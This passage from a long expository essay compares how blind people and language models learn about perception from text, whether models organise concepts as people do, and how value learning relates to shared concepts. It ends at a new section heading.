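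Ten-year-olds can reason about many things after hearing about as much language as these small models are trained on, so they must be drawing on something the models lack. Children can see and touch things, try out actions and ask questions, and they are born with brains already shaped by evolution. Any of these could make up for a shortage of words. Models may need so much text because they have to get from it what a child gets in other ways. If so, their success would make language seem more important for human intelligence than it is.

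Failures would be hard to interpret too. If a network trained only on video could not understand false beliefs, the cause might be that it lacked language, had never interacted with anyone, or was the wrong kind of learner. A more informative experiment would train two identical networks on recordings of children's daily lives, one with the speech and one without, and give both the same non-verbal tests. This would show how much speech adds to what a network can learn from video, although both networks would only observe the children's lives, without acting in them.

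## How much about the world can be learned from words alone?

Sighted children see dogs and also hear people talk about them, so it is hard to tell how much of their knowledge of dogs came from words. It is easier to tell with people born blind, at least for colour and light. They can't learn what colour a banana is by touch, hearing or smell, so whatever they know about colour probably comes from other people.

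The philosopher John Locke thought people could learn very little from words alone. *Aligning sensations* recounts his 1690 story of a blind man who studied hard to understand the names of colours and finally announced that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet.

### What people born blind know about sight

In 1985, Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described a blind four-year-old, Kelli, who understood a good deal about seeing. When they told her to look, she held out her hands. When they asked her to stop her mother from seeing an object, she hid it in her pocket. She also knew that objects have colours, which sighted people could see and she could not.

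In *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye*, Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2019) tested how detailed such knowledge is in adults. They asked 25 people born blind and 22 sighted people to rate how similar pairs of verbs were in meaning, and compared each group's average ratings with those of 266 other sighted people. For verbs of seeing, such as "peek" and "stare", the correlation was 0.81 for the blind group and 0.84 for the sighted group. For verbs about light, such as "glow" and "flash", the correlations were 0.93 and 0.91, respectively. Both groups distinguished quick looks from long ones and steady lights from flickering ones.

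Bedny and colleagues think it unlikely that people give such ratings just by knowing which words are used in similar sentences, without understanding what a flash is. Their reasons are that ratings of this kind predict how people categorise things, and that blind people also define these verbs sensibly. One blind adult explained "notice" by saying you could sit on a rocking chair "and not notice the color of it at all".

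Blind people know less than sighted people about how particular things look. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) gave 20 blind and 20 sighted people cards naming 30 animals and asked them to sort the animals by shape, skin texture and colour. They also measured how easily sighted people could describe each feature, using an index that is higher when people need few words and choose the same ones.

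| Feature | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | Ease of description |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

In other tasks, 15 of the 20 blind participants and 19 of the 20 sighted ones judged elephants to be bigger than rhinos. But only the sighted group consistently judged bears larger than cows, or giraffes taller than elephants. Half of the blind participants thought hippos have fur.

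Animals may be unusually hard to learn about from words alone. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that blind and sighted people disagreed more about how similar different birds or mammals are than about how similar places are, such as a swamp and a bay. Blind people can also know a fact without using it much. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables, but did not use colour when sorting them into groups.

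### Description or inference?

The table shows that sighted people described colour more easily than any other feature, but blind and sighted people agreed about it least. This suggests that blind people don't learn about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions. If they did, they should know most about the features that are easiest to describe.

Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. For example, someone who learns that an ostrich is a bird can work out that it has wings and feathers. When participants were asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe differed most in shape from the other two, most sighted people chose the parrot, but most blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Such inference helps little with colour, because animals as different as polar bears, swans and sheep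 are all white.

Other explanations are possible. People may rarely mention the colours of animals in conversation. Or blind people may find descriptions of shape easier to learn from because they have felt round things but have no experience to connect with "white". Kim and colleagues accept that they cannot fully rule out this second explanation, which comes from Locke.

Blind people understand the reasons for objects' colours much better than they know the colours themselves. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes a later study in which only half of 20 blind participants said that bananas are yellow. But like sighted people, they expected two strawberries or two stop signs to be the same colour, and thought this less likely for two books. Both groups also made similar judgements about invented objects from an imaginary island, so they could not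 have relied on remembered facts about those objects. Bedny, the study's senior author, says in the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021) that conversation conveys a deep understanding of colour better than it conveys arbitrary facts about it.

In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours various objects were likely to have. Both groups estimated more colours for a fairy-tale book than for an instruction manual, and one blind participant explained that colours grab a child's attention. Across 60 objects, the estimates correlated strongly with other people's ratings of how useful it would be for each object to have many colours (0.82 for the blind group and 0.84 for the sighted group).

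Savic objects in *Seeing Through Language* that explanations based on inference are circular, because a blind child must first learn from language the knowledge that the inferences rely on. This is a good reason to think inference cannot be the whole explanation. But a child who has learned a few facts about birds could still infer many more, so the remaining problem is how the child learns which things are birds and what birds are like.

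### How patterns of words carry information

Part of the answer may be that words with similar meanings tend to appear near the same other words. Suppose that in a small collection of texts, three animal names appear near "nest", "field" and "milk" this many times (the numbers are invented):

| | "nest" | "field" | "milk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Crow | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Goat | 0 | 3 | 4 |

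A program can measure how similar two rows are by multiplying the numbers in each column, adding up the results and dividing by the product of the rows' lengths. The length of a row is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, which is 5 for all three animals. The similarity of robin and crow is (4×3 + 3×4 + 0×0) / (5×5) = 0.96. For crow and goat it is (3×0 + 4×3 + 0×4) / (5×5) = 0.48.

Now suppose the texts mention a robin's feathers and a goat's hair, but not what covers a crow. A program that fills in the missing fact from the most similar animal will correctly guess that crows have feathers, even though it has never seen a bird.

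Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan tested this idea in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, using programs that learn about words by predicting the words around them. The programs did well above chance at identifying whether an animal has fur, feathers, scales or bare skin, and they grouped the animals partly as people had. They captured much less about colour than about shape. For the verbs in Bedny's study, the programs' word similarities correlated at 0.59 with sighted people's ratings and 0.63 with blind people's. The two groups' ratings correlated at 0.90 with each other, so these programs recovered only part of what people know.

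In *Reply to Lewis et al* (2019), Kim, Elli and Bedny agree that language is probably a key source of blind people's knowledge, but doubt that people learn by tracking words in this way. They point out that the program made mistakes no person made, such as giving goldfish feathers. Still, the two explanations overlap, because a program that fills in a fact about crows from what it has learned about robins is making a crude inference from one member of a kind to another. It goes wrong when it groups things by the wrong similarity. For instance, goldfish and canaries are both pets, but a person knows that being a pet has nothing to do with having feathers.

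Word counts can also mislead because people tend to mention what is unusual. Ostarek and colleagues found that in film and television subtitles, "elephant" appears more often with "white", "pink" and "blue" than with "gray". Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) note in *Reply to Ostarek et al* that blind people are still more likely to give an animal's usual colour than an unusual one, so they can't just be repeating the colour they hear most often with its name. They probably understand that someone who mentions a black sheep is describing an exception.

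### What language models know about the senses

Large language models learn from whole passages, so they can learn to distinguish a panther from the Pink Panther. Hauptman and colleagues report that a text-only version of GPT-4 described aardvarks as brown and axolotls as pink, while some smaller models gave unusual colours, such as green for bananas. GPT-4 therefore seems to get more of these arbitrary colour facts right than many blind people do, probably because it learned from far more text than anyone could read or remember.

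GPT-4 was less human-like when it estimated how many colours objects have. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.5 with those of individual blind people, and the same with those of sighted people. Blind individuals' estimates had an average correlation of 0.59 with those of a group of sighted people, and sighted individuals' estimates had one of 0.72. The model's explanations are poor evidence of how it arrived at its estimates, because it justified its answer about instruction manuals by referring to "most I've seen", although it had never seen one.

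In 2024, Raja Marjieh and colleagues tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on six kinds of perception: pitch, loudness, colour, consonants, taste and timbre. The models received written descriptions of stimuli, such as numerical codes for colours, and rated how similar each pair of stimuli would seem. Their ratings correlated significantly with people's for all six. The researchers could reconstruct the colour wheel from the colour ratings, with red next to orange, orange next to yellow, and so on back to red.

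This is good evidence that text contains a lot of information about how things look, sound and taste. But people have written books about the colour wheel and musical octaves, and similar colours often have similar numerical codes. So the models may have needed to work out less from ordinary descriptions than the results suggest.

Qihui Xu and colleagues came to a less favourable conclusion in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. They compared human ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini. Some ratings were of non-sensory features, such as how emotionally arousing a word is. Others measured how much people experience what the word refers to through each sense, or through actions with the hands, mouth or other body parts. The models agreed with people most on non-sensory features, less on sensory features and least on motor features.

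The two studies are compatible because they tested different abilities. Marjieh's models compared items within a single sense, while Xu's rated how strongly a word is connected with each sense or part of the body. People often write about which colours look alike, but they have little reason to write about how much they use their legs when gardening.

The evidence that training on images helps is mixed. Xu and colleagues found that models with visual training were closer to people on features related to vision. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4's visual training did not necessarily make it better at judging colours. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) reports that, on a test of sensory words, models that had also learned from images did no better than their text-only counterparts and sometimes did worse. Accuracy ranged from 50% to 70%, and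 most models did worse on words about sight than on words about the other senses. Comparing each model with its text-only counterpart is fairer than comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, which differ in much more than visual training. Learning from images may improve how a model handles pictures without much changing how it handles words.

Drawing is a more direct test of whether a model knows what things look like. *A Vision Check-up for Language Models* (2024) reports that models trained on text, including computer code, could draw many objects and scenes but did badly with textures, precise shapes and the places where objects touch. Even so, the researchers used the models' drawings to train a vision system that worked well on natural images, so the drawings must have had something in common with real scenes.

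Lupyan et al. argue that models also learn from text how the things people perceive are related. They cite a review by Wang, Bedny and colleagues, which draws parallels between blind people and language models and considers which aspects of the visual world both could learn from language. But blind people can also connect words with the world by touching things, moving around and asking questions, which a model trained only on text can't do.

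### Does meaning need a connection to the world?

Grounding is the connection between a symbol and what it stands for, through perception, action or some other route. In 1990, Stevan Harnad compared a system without grounding to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone, where every definition leads only to more Chinese. *A joint language-vision code for grounded language learning* (Yu and Feng, 2026) applies the comparison to modern language models. In Harnad's account, someone who can already recognise horses and stripes can learn from a sentence what a zebra is, without ever having seen one. Similarly, blind people could build their knowledge of colour on words they have grounded in other ways, whereas a text-only model would have no grounded words to start from.

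Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related argument in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in their messages, but never sees the islands. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the islanders. It can keep up small talk, but it cannot help when the other islander is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. They conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning.

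The octopus story wrongly predicted what such a system can do, since language models can give useful advice about sticks and bears. Bender and Koller could reply that the models learned from millions of writers, many of whom knew about bears, while the octopus had only two people to listen to. But then enough text can make up for never having seen a bear, at least for giving advice. Their separate claim about meaning depends on how they define "meaning", so no test score could refute it.

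Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reject that definition. They argued in 2022 that meaning comes largely from the relations between concepts, and that many meaningful words do not clearly refer to anything. For instance, nobody can point to a Tuesday, but anyone who knows how Tuesday relates to Monday and to the week knows what the word means. On this view, a language model could have meaningful concepts if its internal states relate to one another in the right way.

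The experiments bear on this view more directly than on the others, because a similarity rating measures a relation between concepts. The colour results suggest that text-trained models have many of the right relations, and Xu's results suggest that they lack some that involve the body. But relations may not settle what a word refers to. If we moved every name on a perfectly even colour wheel round by the same amount, each name would refer to a different colour, but the similarities between them would stay the same. Text contains other clues, such as statements that blood is red and grass is green. A follower of Harnad would say that these only connect words to more words, while Piantadosi and Hill could reply that a rich enough set of relations leaves few ways to match words to the wrong things.

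In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), David Chalmers argues that there could be "pure thinkers", beings that think without having any senses. If he is right, we can't conclude that language models don't think just because they lack senses, though they still might not. Studies of blind people can't test his claim, because blind people have other senses. The models' ratings can't test it either, because someone who doubts that models think will also doubt that producing the ratings involved thought.

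### What people leave out of text

People do not write down everything they know, partly because some things are too obvious to mention. Bedny and colleagues suggest that people are more likely to mention that zebras have stripes than that they have mouths, and *Kiki or Bouba?* (2023) notes that people typically do not write down visual common sense. A model can fill many of these gaps by inference. For example, it can infer that zebras probably have mouths because they eat grass. It is harder to infer whether bears are bigger than cows. Blind people also had trouble with such facts, but a model is more likely to have encountered them in writing.

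Bodily skill is harder to put into words. A cycling instructor can tell a beginner to steer towards the side they are falling to, but neither the instructor nor most other cyclists could say exactly how far or how fast. Video would show a model how a rider moves, but not what it feels like to lose balance and recover it. A robot might learn this by trying to ride. Xu's results do not measure such skills, because the ratings were of how much an activity involves each part of the body, not whether anyone can do it.

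People also struggle to describe experience itself. The psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman observed in 1970 that we can easily say orange is more like red than blue, but can say nothing significant about what it is like to see orange. A blind person or a language model can learn that scarlet is close to crimson and that people call it a loud colour. But neither can learn what scarlet looks like from any amount of text, because sighted writers cannot put that into words. Much the same may be true of pain and fear, which could matter for understanding what people value.

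## Do language models organise concepts as people do?

A language model can give accurate information about lemons and tennis balls and still relate them to other things in ways that people would not. Researchers look for human-like organisation in three ways. They compare a model's answers with people's, for example by asking both which of three objects is the odd one out. They compare the model's similarity structure, meaning which things have similar internal representations, with that of people. And they test whether the model uses that structure by altering its internal state and checking whether its behaviour changes as the structure predicts.

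A model that passes one of these tests may fail the others. It might have learned from psychology textbooks how people usually answer, without organising concepts that way internally. It could also have a human-like arrangement of concepts that doesn't affect its behaviour. In Lupyan, Zettersten and colleagues' symposium *The role of language in human and machine intelligence*, Sean Trott added that the same test may not measure the same ability in a person and a model. Researchers have more basis for comparing people with animals, which share our evolutionary history.

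### Measuring similarity structure

Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems treat the same things as similar and different. A common way to measure it is representational similarity analysis. The researcher takes every pair of items, records how similar each system treats them as being, and checks whether both systems put the pairs in the same order. Suppose people rate the similarity of four objects from 0 to 10, and we calculate the similarity of a model's internal states for the same objects on a scale from 0 to 1 (the numbers are invented):

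| Pair | People | Model | People's rank | Model's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon, orange | 9 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| Lemon, tennis ball | 6 | 0.30 | 2 | 4 |
| Orange, tennis ball | 5 | 0.35 | 3 | 3 |
| Tennis ball, brick | 3 | 0.50 | 4 | 2 |
| Orange, brick | 2 | 0.20 | 5 | 5 |
| Lemon, brick | 1 | 0.10 | 6 | 6 |

The rank correlation is ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a pair's two ranks and n is the number of pairs. Two pairs differ by 2 ranks and the others agree, so Σd² = 8 and ρ = 1 − 48/210 = 0.77. In the pairs that differ, people put the tennis ball near the lemon, perhaps because both are yellow, while the model puts it near the brick, perhaps because both come from factories.

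Even a perfect score would not establish that a model organises concepts as people do. The calculation uses only the order of the pairs, so a model that barely distinguished a lemon from a brick could still score 1. The result also depends on which items are compared. With twenty fruits and twenty building materials, any system that separated the two groups would get many of the pairs in roughly the right order, even if it captured nothing about how fruits differ. The score also doesn't show why lemons and oranges are close together. People might group them by taste, while a model might group them because they appear in the same recipes. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity alone cannot establish what a representation is about, and that researchers need to study what the representation does in the working system.

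### Millions of odd-one-out choices

The largest comparisons use sets of three objects. In an example from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), people may group a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, because both are food, but not if it is wine, because milk and wine are both drinks. The advantage of this method is that changing the third object reveals different reasons for grouping the same things.

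In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave two models the 4.7 million sets of three objects that online workers had already judged, drawn from a list of 1,854 everyday objects. People and Gemini Pro Vision saw photographs, while GPT-3.5 read short descriptions. These sets were only 0.44% of those possible, so the researchers used a program to estimate the rest of the structure.

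The program gives each object a weight of zero or more on each of several dozen dimensions. To estimate how similar two objects are, it multiplies their weights on each dimension and adds up the results. It then adjusts the weights until they predict which two objects the person or model tends to keep together. The dimensions have no preset meanings, so the researchers look at the objects with the largest weights on each one and give it a label, such as "animal-related".

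Du and colleagues kept 66 dimensions for each system. Thirty-one of GPT-3.5's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's correlated with a human dimension at above 0.4. People and both models had dimensions for animals, food, electronics and transport. Only people had dimensions for red, white or tubular things, which fits the earlier evidence about sensory features. The models divided some categories more finely than people did, for instance by separating vegetables from other food.

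This is good evidence that the models sorted everyday objects along many of the same dimensions as people. But dimensions that correlate at 0.4 share only 16% of their variance, so some of the matches are weak. The descriptions given to GPT-3.5 came from sources such as WordNet and Wikipedia, which usually give an object's category and may not mention its colour, and this could have encouraged the model to sort by category. Both models are also several generations old.

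The experiment also shows why a model's answers and its internal structure need separate tests. For 48 of the objects, Du and colleagues compared the choices of two other models with the distances between their internal states. The correlation was 0.55 for Llama 3.1 and 0.38 for Qwen2-VL, which processes images. Qwen2-VL's choices matched people's judgements fairly well (0.70), but its internal distances matched them much less (0.42). However, the researchers measured those distances in the part of the model that processes images, so later layers may have had a more human-like arrangement.

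People's concepts stay much the same whether they list an object's features, pick the odd one out or rate pairs. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) reports that GPT-3's odd-one-out choices accounted for 69 to 82% of the variance in people's results on such tasks. But GPT-3's conceptual structure changed with the way the researchers questioned it, and some of its results shared less than half their variance with each other. Newer models may be more consistent, but an experiment with only one task can't show whether they are.

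Language models' internal representations have also had some success in predicting people's choices. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) found that they predicted odd-one-out judgements, but less accurately than the limit of about 68% set by how often people agree with each other.

### Do different models converge?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whether they learn from text, images or something else. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. The paper gives three reasons to expect convergence: fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training tends to favour simple solutions.

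They also prove that a learner trained on pictures and one trained on text would converge in an idealised world where every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description. Each learner makes the similarity of two things equal to their pointwise mutual information, log [P(a,b) / (P(a)P(b))], which measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. If forks appear near knives eight times as often as chance predicts, the value is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. In this world, forks and knives occur together equally often in pictures and in text, so both learners arrive at the same similarities.

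Real pictures and descriptions do not match one to one like this. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof fails when a picture and its description contain different information, and that no picture easily conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech".

Huh and colleagues compared language and vision models using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image and its caption, they found the ten other captions that a language model represented as most similar to the caption, and the ten other images that a vision model represented as most similar to the image. The score was the share of the ten captions that belonged to one of the ten images. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues say they do not know whether this is strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment.

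Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, suspected that the models agreed partly because the collection of items was so small. If a collection contains only two cars, each is likely to be the other's nearest neighbour for any model that recognises cars. In a collection with thousands of cars, the nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose for a vision model, but a caption about the same make for a language model. When they expanded the collection to 15 million items, the score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models or pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in large collections.

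Agreement between text and image models held up when Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten. The models therefore share broad categories but arrange the members of each differently. Longer captions increased agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words. Better language models tended to align more closely with image models, but this trend levelled off among recent ones, at least when the researchers judged the language models by tests of reasoning and knowledge.

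Chance can raise these scores as well. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that some measures give higher scores to networks with larger internal states, even if the networks have nothing in common. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs, so a high score by chance is more likely. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the images, measured the scores that remained, and corrected the original scores for this effect. The correlation between alignment and language ability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a measure of overall arrangement, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours.

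Researchers disagree about what to conclude from this. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that correcting for the choice of layers can remove the trend in overall arrangement, so wider convergence remains possible. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says there is no consensus on what the models are converging towards. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) attributes some of the similarity to the models' shared design, because untrained language models with random starting values scored 0.864 for similarity to one another, while trained ones scored 0.612. There is good evidence that models agree on broad categories, but not that they share a single detailed map of reality.

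### The world or the language?

Even when language models and people agree on broad categories, the models may not have inherited those concepts from human language. Cats resemble one another in shape, behaviour and ancestry, so any capable learner might group them together. A language model could then match people because both learned about the same world, with text serving only as a source of data about it.

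Studying networks that learn without words can help separate the two explanations. Du and colleagues tested SimCLR, which learns from images without labels, and found hardly any dimensions that reflected meaning rather than just appearance. This suggests that seeing objects is not enough to learn human categories such as food or tools, and that language supplies something more. But SimCLR is a fairly simple vision system that never uses the objects. A robot that cooked and repaired things might develop those categories without having words for them.

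Another test is to compare languages that divide the world differently. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, while English has one word for both. Researchers could train identical networks on Russian and English texts about the same subjects, then measure how sharply each separated the two blues. The networks should agree if the structure of their concepts comes from the world, but each should resemble speakers of its own language if that structure comes from vocabulary.

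The kind of text matters too. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) describes a network with 109 million parameters that learned from text accompanying 940 million web images. Its alignment with vision models was 0.184, compared with 0.154 for a language model with 72 billion parameters. The two networks were also trained differently, so the text may not explain the whole difference. Both explanations could be partly right, since the world may mostly shape the concept of "cat", while "furniture" and "debt" depend more on human purposes and conventions.

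### Typical birds and compact categories

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, looked for mismatches between language models and people within categories. They used 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture, from psychology experiments of the 1970s. A program grouped the items by how each of more than 40 language models represented them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with the human categories, the models reached about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT, a 2018 model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, so models many times its size had no clear advantage.

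The models did much worse on typicality. People consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, so in a human-like arrangement "robin" should be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. For most models, the correlation between closeness and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2. The layers that separated categories best tended to do worst on typicality. In the symposium by Lupyan and colleagues, Anna Ivanova similarly reports that language models easily distinguish possible events from impossible ones, but are less reliable at distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

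We cannot tell from these distances between words how a model would answer if asked whether robins or penguins are more typical birds. It might answer correctly by using information that the distances do not capture. Shani and colleagues also needed access to the models' internal states, so they could not test the leading closed models.

They then measured how compactly people and models categorise, using a relative of the trade-off that Zaslavsky and colleagues applied to colour words. The cost of a set of categories is

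I(X;C) + β × distortion

Here I(X;C) is complexity in bits, as in the mushroom example, and distortion is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its category. The formula gives lower values for the groups derived from models than for the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress information more, whereas people keep distinctions that help them reason flexibly.

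However, the comparison favours the models, because the program that formed their groups makes the distances within each group small, which improves their score on Shani and colleagues' measure. People never tried to minimise those distances. Human categories can therefore be efficient for communication, as colour words are, and still score poorly. This makes the typicality results better evidence of a mismatch than the compression results.

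### Extending a new pattern

Two learners can agree about familiar things and still generalise differently. Wilson and Frank (2026), in *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, tested this with a made-up verb, "blorked". People saw active sentences with blanks, such as "The ___ has always blorked the ___", and learned which nouns belonged in which blank. In one experiment, the verb's subjects were always white things and its objects always red things, a pattern no English verb follows. The participants then filled in passive sentences, such as "The ___ has always been blorked by the ___".

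The 40 people in the analysis did about as well with passive sentences as with active ones, although they had never seen the made-up verb "blorked" in the passive. Some thought of a meaning for it, but this did not reliably help. All the language models did worse with the passive. In another experiment, the verb's subjects were people and its objects were drinks, so "blorked" resembled "drank" or "sipped", and some of the models then succeeded. Wilson and Frank conclude that people applied a general rule about sentence form, while the models relied on analogy with verbs they already knew. This is the opposite of the common criticism that language models learn form without meaning.

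The contrast may be less sharp than it looks. Across their two experiments with people, Wilson and Frank excluded 38 of 118 participants, mostly for failing to learn the pattern in the active sentences. Those who remained were probably better than average at finding rules, and may have treated the task as a puzzle. The largest model had 2.8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the leading models of 2026. The results are still a good reason to test a model on new cases before concluding that it has a human concept.

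### Looking for concepts inside models

Researchers can test whether a model uses its similarity structure by changing its internal states. In 2024, Anthropic used a second neural network to break the internal states of its model Claude 3 Sonnet into millions of simpler features. One feature was active when text in several languages mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge and when photographs showed it. When the researchers amplified this feature, the model kept mentioning the bridge, which showed that the feature affected what the model wrote as well as correlating with a human concept.

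Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, asked whether such interventions carry over from one model to another. For each word, they calculated the change in a model's internal state that would most increase its tendency to produce that word. They then looked for a rotation that would map one model's changes onto another's. A rotation preserves angles and lengths, so it can do this only if the two models arrange the words in roughly the same shape.

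Researchers fitted a rotation using 1,446 words, then used it to transfer the difference between "elephant" and "dog" from a text-only version of Llama to Qwen3-VL, a model that also processes images. When they added the result to Qwen3-VL's representation of a photograph of a dog, the model identified the animal as an elephant. The method also worked with image classifiers that were not trained on text. But people chose the 1,000 categories those classifiers learned, so this does not show that vision alone leads to human concepts.

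This is better evidence of shared structure than a similarity score, because the structure affects what the models do. But the researchers began with a list of words, so their method would miss any concepts a model might use that people have no name for.

Researchers are also far from a complete list of the concepts in any large model. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey reports that Anthropic's team has shifted its focus from fully explaining neural networks, which has proved difficult, to safety work that can produce benefits within 18 months. The team has had more success with tools that translate internal activity into text, and Anthropic runs monitors based on them, but the team does not think they are reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A translation into English also must use English concepts, so a readable translation is only weak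 evidence that the model's own concepts are human.

### Whose concepts?

Human conceptual structure also varies a lot, since languages divide up colours and numbers differently. Most of the human data in these comparisons come from a narrow group. Du and colleagues relied on English-speaking online workers, and Wilson and Frank recruited only Americans who grew up speaking English and no other language. A model that matched these participants perfectly could still match most of the world's people poorly.

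In *Which Humans?* (2023), Mohammad Atari, Joseph Henrich and colleagues gave GPT questions from the World Values Survey and compared its answers with those of people in dozens of countries. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less GPT's answers resembled those of its people (r = −0.70). GPT also tended to group things by category (a train with a bus) rather than by relationship (a train with tracks), as people in Western countries do more often than people elsewhere.

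The concepts in some models may also be closer to English than to other languages. Chris Wendler and colleagues suggest this about Llama 2 in *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024). When the model translated words between other languages, such as from French to Chinese, the English word was often the most likely output in the middle layers, and the Chinese word became the most likely only near the final layer. Llama 2 learned mostly from English text, so a model trained on a more even mix of languages might not behave this way.

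Changing the language of a question can change a model's answers. Jackson Lu and colleagues found in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (2025) that both GPT and the Chinese model ERNIE gave more holistic answers in Chinese than in English, meaning answers that put more weight on context and relationships. A model may therefore have learned several ways of organising the world, and use the one that fits the language of the conversation. This is some help to speakers of Chinese, but much less to speakers of Tsimane' or Pirahã, because there is very little text in those languages for a model to learn from.

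## Does sharing human concepts make human values easier to learn?

Even if a language model groups and relates things much as its users do, it still has to learn what they want. One method is to infer the goals that would explain people's choices. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with rewards and looks for behaviour that earns them.

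### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Suppose a father loses a game of chess to his daughter. He could have made the same moves whether he was trying to win and played badly or let her win on purpose.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how general this problem is. It models a person as a reward function R, which scores every action in every situation, and a planner p, which turns those scores into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, π = p(R). Any reward function fits any behaviour, because some possible planner ignores R and produces π regardless. Watching for longer does not help, since the result holds even for an observer who can already predict everything the person will do.

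When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. They find that some absurd explanations are about as simple as any can be. One is that the father wanted to make exactly the moves he made and chose them perfectly. Another is that he wanted to avoid all those moves and always did the opposite of what he wanted.

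Even a sensible explanation has an opposite that is about equally simple. If a program describes someone who seeks happiness and usually chooses well, adding two minus signs, one to the rewards and one to the planner, makes it describe someone who seeks misery and usually chooses badly. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that realistic explanations are longer than the absurd ones because they have to include details such as how much an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate.

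People often agree about one another's goals and mistakes, though. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions about what others probably want and what counts as a reasonable choice. They call these normative assumptions and think nobody can derive them from observation alone. For instance, most of us assume that someone who drops a glass and swears did not mean to drop it.

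Novels, advice columns and court reports are full of such judgements, so a model trained on text can learn how people tell mistakes from wishes. This doesn't refute the theorem, because writing is also behaviour, and someone still has to decide to trust what people write about each other. But that one broad assumption replaces thousands of smaller ones that developers would otherwise have to specify.

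### Mistakes about the situation

People also choose badly because they misunderstand their situation. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who stands in a bike lane without realising what it is. An observer who assumes that everyone knows about bike lanes might conclude that this person wants a bicycle to hit them.

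Rane and colleagues tested a similar case with simulated walkers in a simple grid. Imagine that Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. If she doesn't realise that she can walk through the building, she goes to the restaurant. One program inferred only what the walker wanted. Another inferred both the reward function R and the walker's own understanding of the map, T̃, from the route ζ:

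P(R, T̃ | ζ) = P(ζ | R, T̃) P(R, T̃) / P(ζ)

In the hardest case, the walker could reach the preferred goal on only one of three maps without using the shortcuts. The first program confidently inferred the wrong preference, while the second got it right. The researchers also showed the routes to 100 people, whose answers were much closer to the second program's.

The second program had an easier task than an assistant would have in real life, because the researchers had specified that some walkers overlook the shortcuts. An assistant has to infer which misunderstandings are plausible. A model that shares people's concepts should be better at this, but it also needs to detect when a particular person lacks one of them.

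### The pointers problem

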